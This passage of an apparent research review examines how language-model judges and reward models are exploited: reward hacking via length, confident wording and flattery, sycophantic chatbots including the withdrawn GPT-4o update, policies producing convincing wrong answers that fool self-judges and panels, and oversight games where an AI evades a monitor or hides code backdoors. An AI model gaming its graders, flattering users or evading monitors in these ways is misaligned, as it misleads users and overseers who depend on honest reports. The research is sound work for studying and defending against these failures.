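Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that gives full marks to answers of a target length and fewer to shorter or longer ones. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting policy about as often as those trained on the reward models. The language models that judged these contests may favour length, but that can't fully explain the result. Choosing the longest of eight answers on WebGPT gave longer text (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of contests. The researchers suspect that the penalty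 for moving away from the starting policy ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

Removing the preference for length from the labels sometimes works. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the new policy wrote shorter answers than it had before training and beat the policy from the ordinary run 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed.

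Later work corrects for length when comparing finished models. In the AlpacaEval test, a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) fits a statistical model to the verdicts, with the difference in length as one term, then sets that term to zero to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction makes it harder to win by writing more, but a chatbot trained on the uncorrected verdicts would still be rewarded for length.

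Newer judges have the same bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three commercial language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, while keeping the rest of the content the same. They then rewrote each result back into a plain version, so that both versions had been through rewriting. For each feature, they compared the judges' choices on 100 pairs with the majority choice of three people. Overall, judges preferred the wordier version about 60% of the time. The commercial models differed most from people on length and on vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

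### Confidence

A judge that favours confidence may be rewarding certainty or penalizing doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the two separately. The reward model it tested gave plain statements an average score of 4.03. Adding words of certainty lowered the score to 0.82, and hedged statements scored lower still. In the human comparisons, raters did not favour words of certainty either, but they marked answers down for hedging. The reward model may therefore have learned to penalize doubt from people.

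Confidence can also be stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to answers from a standard test of reward models. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with a high confidence score to the one with a low score, whether the answer was good or bad. When a bad answer had a high confidence score and a good answer had a low one, the reward models chose the bad answer much more often than without the scores.

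More recent reward models have a similar problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer, although a good judge should prefer the hedged one because it at least warns the reader. Hedging the *correct* answer also lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Policies trained on such judges become overconfident. Leng and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with PPO and found that accuracy generally improved, but stated confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. One of their remedies retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. On school arithmetic problems, this reduced the average gap between the larger model's stated confidence and its accuracy by 6.4 percentage points and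 raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

Their other remedy leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and calculates the reward as

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if the policy states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. This discourages confidence in answers that the judge considers poor. If the judge overrates a wrong answer, though, the policy still earns more by being confident about it.

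A policy can become overconfident even when its judge is unbiased, because a reward based on a perfect answer key may still give it no reason to report doubt. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The model became overconfident when the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the reward also penalized the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, the model's confidence matched its accuracy well.

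### Flattery

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it seeks a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it, and often gave up correct answers when the user expressed doubt.

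To look for the cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer human raters had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The raters also favored truthfulness.

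They then tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which combined human labels for helpfulness with AI labels for harmlessness, much as in *Constitutional AI*. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the model scored an answer that agreed with the user's mistake and one that corrected it. It scored the flattering answer higher than a brief correction without reasons 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates the effect of flattery, because the flattering answers were elaborate and persuasive and the brief corrections were not. When the corrections explained the mistake, the model usually scored them higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

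Optimizing for this judge's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers from an ordinary policy reduced two of the three forms that Sharma and colleagues measured, but two forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when this training began, so earlier training stages must also have contributed.

In a harsher test, the researchers instructed a policy to flatter and drew 4,096 answers about each misconception. For about three quarters of the hardest misconceptions, at least one answer was truthful, but the Claude 2 judge picked a truthful answer for only about a quarter. So when a truthful answer was available, the judge still chose a flattering one about two thirds of the time.

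Commercial language models may favour flattery more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. The three commercial models they used as judges preferred the more flattering answer in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the human figure, based on 100 pairs, has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

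The four reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people on about 40% of individual pairs. Two raters who each choose the flattering answer half the time, for unrelated reasons, would disagree on half the pairs. Similar rates therefore don't show that a judge chooses flattering answers for the same reasons people do.

Recent studies question how much human preferences are to blame for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and graded whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares data from different stages of training and also disputes that preferences are the cause.

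### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a flattering chatbot had more to do with user feedback than with an AI judge. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

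The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before release, and it trusted the favourable results.

In this case, the people being flattered gave the ratings. In the studies by Sharma and Bharadwaj, paid raters compared answers written in response to someone else's opinion, so their choices may understate how much users like being told they are right.

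### A prompt optimizer that learned a judge's vocabulary

A judge's preferences can be exploited without changing the policy's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that check contracts and code. One language model, the agent, does the checking by following written instructions. A second, the optimizer, rewrites those instructions to raise the agent's score. Part of that score comes from a judge that compares the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's.

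The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. Although nobody had given it this information, the optimizer changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of these terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no better at identifying defects in contracts.

The judge, the agent and the optimizer all came from two capability tiers of one family of leading commercial models released in 2026, so the judge that the optimizer fooled was neither old nor very weak. However, Wahi is the only author, reports single runs, and doesn't give the number of explanations behind these two rates. A single set would need at least 65 explanations to produce both percentages, but the contract suites that used this kind of judge had at most 19 cases each. The judge may therefore have graded different sets of explanations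 before and after the change, which would make the size of the gain uncertain.

### Whether a more capable judge would help

Some evidence suggests that more capable judges are less swayed by confident language. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added confident or doubtful phrases to answers. All five of its judges changed some verdicts, but the more capable ones were generally more robust. Those judges are now old. For flattery, Bharadwaj's commercial judges did worse than reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, although the commercial judges were almost certainly more capable. The two groups also differed in their training and in how they gave verdicts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

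Greater capability should help most when a judge lacks the knowledge to spot a wrong answer. Sharma's hardest misconceptions were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and the Claude 2 preference model chose flattery most often in those cases. A more knowledgeable judge would presumably recognize more of these errors.

But a judge can fail to use information it already has. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the preference model scored. Selecting on its scores then produced less sycophantic answers, even though its weights had not changed. Instructions don't always help. Wahi's judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge had identified the relevant lines but misjudged them, describing the error handling as defensive. Rewriting its instructions four times did not improve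 its agreement with the reference scores.

Other biases exaggerate slight preferences in the training labels. In the training data for Bharadwaj's reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. On the controlled pairs, the reward models favoured jargon far more often than people did. A judge that learned people's preferences more accurately would exaggerate them less.

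A judge that closely matches its human raters can still reward the wrong thing. People chose answers with lists 65.5% of the time when the alternative had none, and on the controlled pairs the reward models agreed with people about lists roughly 87% of the time. If that preference is a mistake, a more capable judge trained on the same labels will probably make it too. Correcting the mistake requires different labels or explicit rules, as when Bai and colleagues stopped rewarding evasive refusals.

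Changing the labels raises the question of whose preferences to follow. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra comparisons in which the losing answer had an exaggerated bias. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements on jargon and vagueness. Disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already favoured flattering answers less often than people did, and retraining widened the gap. That made them worse on flattery by the study's measure, but someone who wants a chatbot to flatter less than people like might consider it an improvement.

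## A model trained on its own verdicts

The simplest way to make judge and policy equally capable is to use one model for both. The model answers a question and is then prompted to score its own answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If this worked reliably, a model could keep improving even on problems where people can't check its answers.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on its own verdicts. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each out of five. DPO then made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Over two rounds, the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%.

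The model's answers also grew to 2.3 times their original length, which may explain some of the wins. Its accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the model was exploiting its own judgment. A successor, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), added a length control and trained the model to judge as well as to answer.

Exploitation can happen even when the model's weights don't change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 college application essays five times, guided by scores and comments from GPT-3.5 acting as judge. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation was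 clear when the model writing the essays and the judge had seen the same number of earlier rounds, but statistically insignificant when they had seen different numbers. It was milder with GPT-4.

Pan and colleagues suspect that a model misreads the scoring guide in the same way whether it is writing or judging, so its edits drift toward an essay that it overrates in both roles. Christiano had argued that an agent cannot take advantage of a mistake it shares with its judge. That may be true of deliberate exploitation, but a model can keep revising toward a shared mistake without knowing that it is one.

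### More convincing wrong answers

Neither study checked the model's verdicts against an answer key. Zhou did, using Qwen3 models and the GSM8K arithmetic problems. In each of two rounds, the model gave four answers to each of 128 problems, then scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the key. It accepted answers that scored at least 0.5. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to favour accepted answers over rejected answers to the same problem. Zhou switched off the model's reasoning mode and had it return only a final answer and a brief trace. This kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that it could accept as judge.

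Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 71.6% of its own answers to the 1,319 test problems, though only 20.9% were right. After training, it accepted 93.8%, and 20.2% were right. In longer runs of five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy didn't improve.

The untrained judge already accepted about 65% of wrong answers, so most of the final gap existed before training. Training raised the rate to about 91%. An untrained copy of the judge also accepted far more of the trained policy's wrong answers than of the original ones, which means the judge had not simply become more lenient. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly laid out with faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than before, so the policy had not learned to pad its answers.

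To check that the judge's reward was the cause, Zhou repeated the training with rewards from the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

Making the model larger improved both roles at once but gave little protection. On a subset of 128 test problems, the final gap was 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 61 for the 4-billion, 62 for the 8-billion and 53 for the 14-billion.

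However, exploitation did not occur in every run. Zhou used Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as both the judge and the model being trained, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no gain in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. Meta's Llama 3.1 showed a weaker effect, probably because it was a strict judge that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

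### How large the gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate, and M its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. By the formula behind the earlier worked example, the judge's pass rate is a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F. Subtracting the accuracy a leaves

gap = (1 − a)F − aM.

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had a = 0.209, F = 0.651 and M = 0.036. Wrongly accepted answers added 0.515 to the gap and wrongly rejected ones subtracted 0.008, leaving 0.507. The gap can never exceed 1 − a, because F cannot exceed 1 and M cannot be negative. This ceiling follows from arithmetic alone, so how close training brought the gap to it is more informative. The table compares the two, using accuracy before training to calculate the ceiling.

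| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, arithmetic without reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| 8 billion, arithmetic without reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| 4 billion, arithmetic with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| 4 billion, questions about common misconceptions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | not reported |

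With reasoning on, the gap was 9 to 13 points. It was small mainly because few answers were wrong, and the judge in the third row still accepted more than half of those. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the policy usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where it has the most to learn.

Using the accuracy before training to calculate the largest possible gap assumes that training doesn't lower accuracy. In Wang's most extreme pairing, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, and the gap ended at 98 points, above the 67-point maximum calculated from the starting accuracy.

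Self-judging can work even when the model's initial accuracy is low. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same arithmetic problems, but let it write out its solutions. They asked the model whether each answer was correct and based the reward on the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they used an answer key. This model started only about ten points above Zhou's, so the results probably differed because it could raise its score by reasoning better, while Zhou's answer format left little room for that.

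The improvement did not last when Rentschler and Roberts kept training. Accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions began to fill with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Showing the judge the true answer for 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse.

A similar collapse can happen when the reward depends only on a majority vote among the model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded whichever answer was most common. On two of three training sets, the best accuracy matched what the model achieved when trained with the true answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell as the model began giving nearly the same answer to every problem,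 which earns the maximum reward because all 32 attempts agree. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer, as it did for an unrelated physics problem.

Researchers still don't agree on when training without labels works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), from October, calls the question unsettled.

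### Why a panel of judges did not help

Zhou had several other models score the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers from before and after training. If the policy had learned only its own judge's quirks, these models should have rejected its new wrong answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion (same model as the policy) | 65% | 91% |
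| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3 (4 billion), Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

After training, every judge accepted the policy's errors more often, including one 3.5 times the policy's size. Llama's rate rose by only nine points, so some of what the policy learned was probably specific to Qwen. Even so, requiring all three families to agree was hardly stricter than using Llama alone. The 55% comes from the run most favourable to the panel, and the average over three runs was 65%.

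If the three judges erred independently, all of them would accept a wrong answer 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92 ≈ 48% of the time. The real figure was higher because the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible and fool each judge 90% of the time, while the other half fool each judge 10% of the time. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but here they accept about 36%, nearly all from the plausible half. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three accept 73%.

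Replacing unanimity with a majority vote doesn't solve this problem. Zhou proves that if every judge is more likely to accept more plausible answers, and their verdicts are otherwise independent, then the panel is also more likely to accept more plausible answers. This holds for any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. When all the judges almost always accept the most plausible wrong answers, the panel does too. The proof doesn't cover judges that use evidence other than plausibility, such as the result of running a program.

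Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge not used in the training accepted 56% of the wrong answers before it and 85% after. Rentschler and Roberts also tried averaging the verdicts of four models, including the policy itself, and accuracy collapsed again.

More capable judges may make worse panels in one respect, because they share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this on a standard test in which judges choose the better of two answers. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) judges with independent errors. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had ρ = 0.21 and were equivalent to about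 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but they had ρ = 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, yet their errors were more strongly correlated than those of three Gemini models (ρ = 0.42). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more shared errors among accurate models, though it also found more among models from the same developer. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. These results all concern fixed pairs of answers, whereas training a policy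 against a panel would favor answers that exploit the errors its judges share.

### Solving the problem before judging

Dai had suggested that a very capable grader could work out the right plan itself and give full marks only to a proposal that matched it. Zhou tested a version of this idea on arithmetic. The judge first wrote down its own answer, then accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched.

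Zhou compared this *commit-first* rule with a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure. The 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers with that prompt and 1.2% with the commit-first rule, though it could see the policy's answer in both cases. These figures come from the 128-problem subset, where 1.2% is about one wrong answer. On the full test set, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

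A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of about 7%. Its actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its verdicts. The first prompt did not use the judge's ability to solve the problems, which is different from the judge noticing an error and failing to report it.

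Zhou concludes that committing to an answer first made the difference, but the judge may also have needed more space to work. The ordinary prompt already told it to solve the problem independently, but limited the whole reply to 256 tokens and listed the score before the explanation, so the judge may have had to give a score before writing out any arithmetic. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems for itself could use reasoning and up to 2,048 tokens. A fair test would give both kinds of judge the same space to work.

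The experiment also favoured the judge. Judge and policy had the same weights, but the model solved 93% of the problems as a judge and only about 20% as a policy with its reasoning switched off. If the judge worked under the same restrictions as the policy, it would fail most of the problems that the policy fails, and the limit on its false-positive rate would be too high to offer much protection. The two would probably also make some of the same mistakes, because they are the same model. Zhou acknowledges that the remedy depends on their errors being largely independent.

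Using the independent solution as the training reward prevented the policy from exploiting the Qwen3 judge. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so a reward that was hard to exploit was not enough to teach it arithmetic in these short runs. Three Gemma runs also showed no exploitation with this reward, though one of them had shown none under the ordinary judge either.

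On programming problems, making the judge commit to its own solution first helped only if the judge was good enough at programming. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and used hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. When the same model picked the program it rated highest, the pass rate by its own verdicts exceeded the true rate by 59 points. Committing to a solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of the model's solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better.

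*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the remedy with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs in batches of eight, and the two best from each batch guided the next. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In each of two runs, at least 90 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests, because they also merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. In one of these programs, Opus praised the faulty line as correct.

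When Opus had to commit to its own solution first, none of the 96 programs fooled it in either run. On a second task, reading durations from text, Opus's own solution was wrong, and committing to it first increased the number of bad programs with high scores from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. In one run, the programs got exactly the same hidden-test score as Opus's faulty solution.

The more capable model was not always the better judge. In a separate check, Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. When Haiku was the ordinary judge on that task, only 4 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. Opus's success with the commit-first rule may have been partly luck, since it could have committed to a wrong solution on another attempt. Gozel's study is small, and two of its four tasks were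 too easy to show any exploitation. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges.

Gozel examined 24 default judge settings in eight widely used evaluation tools and found that none uses this remedy. Nine have the judge work through the problem step by step with the answer already in view, much like the prompt that led Zhou's judge to accept 71.9% of wrong answers.

For questions of value, many replies can be good, so the judge can't require a reply to match its own. Training on open-ended tasks can still produce useful results without such a check. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that judged itself did nearly as well on medical and scientific questions as it did with judges of up to 30 billion parameters. But similar final scores don't show how often each judge accepted bad answers.

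Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric instead, and leaves this for future work. Fixing the criteria in advance would stop the policy's answer from influencing them. But the judge would still have to read the answer to decide whether it meets each criterion, and a persuasive answer could mislead it.

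## Fourteen judges, two studies: what sets the pace of exploitation

When one model is both judge and policy, its skills in the two roles change together, so experiments on self-judging can't show which skill matters. Wang distinguishes two accounts. On the *gap account*, exploitation depends on how far the judge is ahead of its policy, so a stronger policy should exploit the same judge sooner, and developers would have to improve the judge whenever the policy improves. On the *judge account*, exploitation depends on the judge's own mistakes, and the policy's strength matters much less. Equal capability would then have no special significance, and a good enough judge could resist exploitation even by a stronger policy.

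*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes exploitation in terms of the gap, as a problem that "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In its experiments, weakening an already weak judge led to faster exploitation. But weakening the judge both widens the gap and lowers the judge's quality, so the result fits either account.

Two sets of training experiments give better evidence. Wang used eight judges, and Lyu and colleagues used seven. One model appears in both studies, so there are fourteen different judges in total.

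### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out a mathematical version of the gap account. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get something past it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_H and E_G are the two ratings. Equal players each win half the time. A Guard that is 100 points behind wins 36% of games, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9%. Only the difference between the ratings matters.

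These ratings measure skill at one game. To relate them to general skill, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They had language models play four games. In Mafia, villagers talk to try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge must pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

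For a Houdini 400 points ahead in general skill, the estimated success rate of oversight was 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely better than chance, because a judge that guesses is right half the time. All four estimates assume that designers divide the gap into the best number of steps, with each newly trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one.

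The results for individual games support the gap account less than the formula suggests. In Debate and Wargames, stronger Guards did better than weaker ones, but stronger Houdinis did hardly any better than weaker ones. The outcome therefore depended mostly on the Guard's skill, as the judge account predicts. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker Houdinis.

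Engels and colleagues also only prompted the models to play these roles. They didn't train any Houdini against a Guard, so their results don't show how quickly a model in training would find a judge's mistakes. They suggest testing the framework next in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Crossing two policies with eight judges

Studies of judge quality usually keep one policy and swap in better judges, but each swap also widens the gap between judge and policy. Wang instead crossed policies with judges, so that some pairings combined a wider gap with a worse judge.

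The two policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and before training they solved 33% and 61% of the held-out arithmetic problems. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and all but one were at least as large as the policies they judged. Wang trained twelve policy-judge pairings with GRPO, two to four times each. The judge stayed fixed during training and had no answer key. It was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward came from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No".

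For each pairing, Wang set the bar for acceptance so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers. If the judge's false-positive rate then rises from F₀ to F, the *fooled fraction* is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

For example, with the small policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the false-positive rate rose from 26.5% to 86%. That is 59.5 percentage points of a possible 73.5, so h is about 0.81. In the table, onset is the step at which h reaches 0.5 and stays there for a second measurement. Depth is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. Qwen, Llama and OLMo are families of open models from three developers.

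| Judge | Policy | Judge's size relative to policy | AUC before training | Onset (step) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 15.5 | 0.885 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 4.9 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 6.3 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 0.842 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 14.9 | 0.829 | 25 | 0.85 |
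| Qwen, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 6.6 | 0.762 | 39 | 0.83 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 0.759 | 19 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 3.1 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.39 | 0.702 | 30 | 0.98 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 2.1 | 0.697 | 46 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.0 | 0.677 | 21 | 0.97 |

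The most telling comparison is between the small policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger policy with the 7-billion one. The 3-billion judge is further ahead of its policy in both size (6.3 times as large, against 4.9) and skill. Wang measures the skill gap as the log odds of the judge's AUC minus the log odds of the policy's accuracy, where the log odds of p are log(p/(1 − p)). The gap is 2.40 for the 3-billion judge and 1.49 for the 7-billion one. If the gap set the pace of exploitation, the 3-billion judge should last at least as long, but it was exploited 3.5 times sooner, at about step 26 instead of 90. With a lower threshold of h = 0.3, the ratio is 2.6.

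Changing one model at a time helps explain this result. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 7-billion one delayed the onset of exploitation from step 26 to about 192 for the small policy, and from step 37 to 90 for the larger one. Replacing the small policy with the larger one had weaker effects, delaying the onset with the 3-billion judge (from step 26 to 37) but making it earlier with the 7-billion judge (from about step 192 to 90).

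On Wang's measure, swapping these policies changes the gap by 1.3 to 1.4, while swapping these judges changes it by at most 0.5. If the gap set the pace, the choice of policy should have mattered more than the choice of judge. 192 is a rough estimate because just one of the four runs reached the threshold. At h = 0.3, both policies fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge at almost the same time, at steps 49 and 45.

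### Why twelve pairings do not settle it

Across the twelve pairings, depth correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to fool better judges less deeply. Depth correlated at only −0.30 with the gap, and that interval includes zero. But the difference between the two correlations is itself uncertain, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, so Wang states that twelve pairings are too few to formally separate the accounts. For onset, neither correlation differs clearly from zero.

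Adding judges alone would not solve this problem. For a given policy, the gap is the log odds of the judge's AUC minus a constant, so a judge with a higher AUC always has a wider gap. The judges in the seven pairings with the small policy therefore rank in the same order under both accounts. Only comparisons between policies can distinguish the two accounts, and Wang had two policies.

AUC also predicts exploitation imperfectly. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC on the larger policy's answers, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge sooner and more deeply. Still, AUC predicted differences between families better than size did. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo), the order that their AUCs predict. Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge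 less deeply.

The 0.6-billion Qwen judge was the only one smaller than its policy, but it was almost as good at arithmetic, solving 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%. Its policy fooled it about as deeply as it fooled the 1.5-billion Qwen judge, and no sooner, though both depths were so close to the maximum of 1 that the smaller judge had almost no room to do worse. It also came from a newer generation of Qwen models. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than their policies.

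No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points on held-out problems. To test whether the judges' rewards were the cause, Wang repeated the training with rewards from the answer key. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). The small policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. So the judges' rewards probably explain why the larger policy failed to improve, but the small one may have been unable to learn much from this training anyway.

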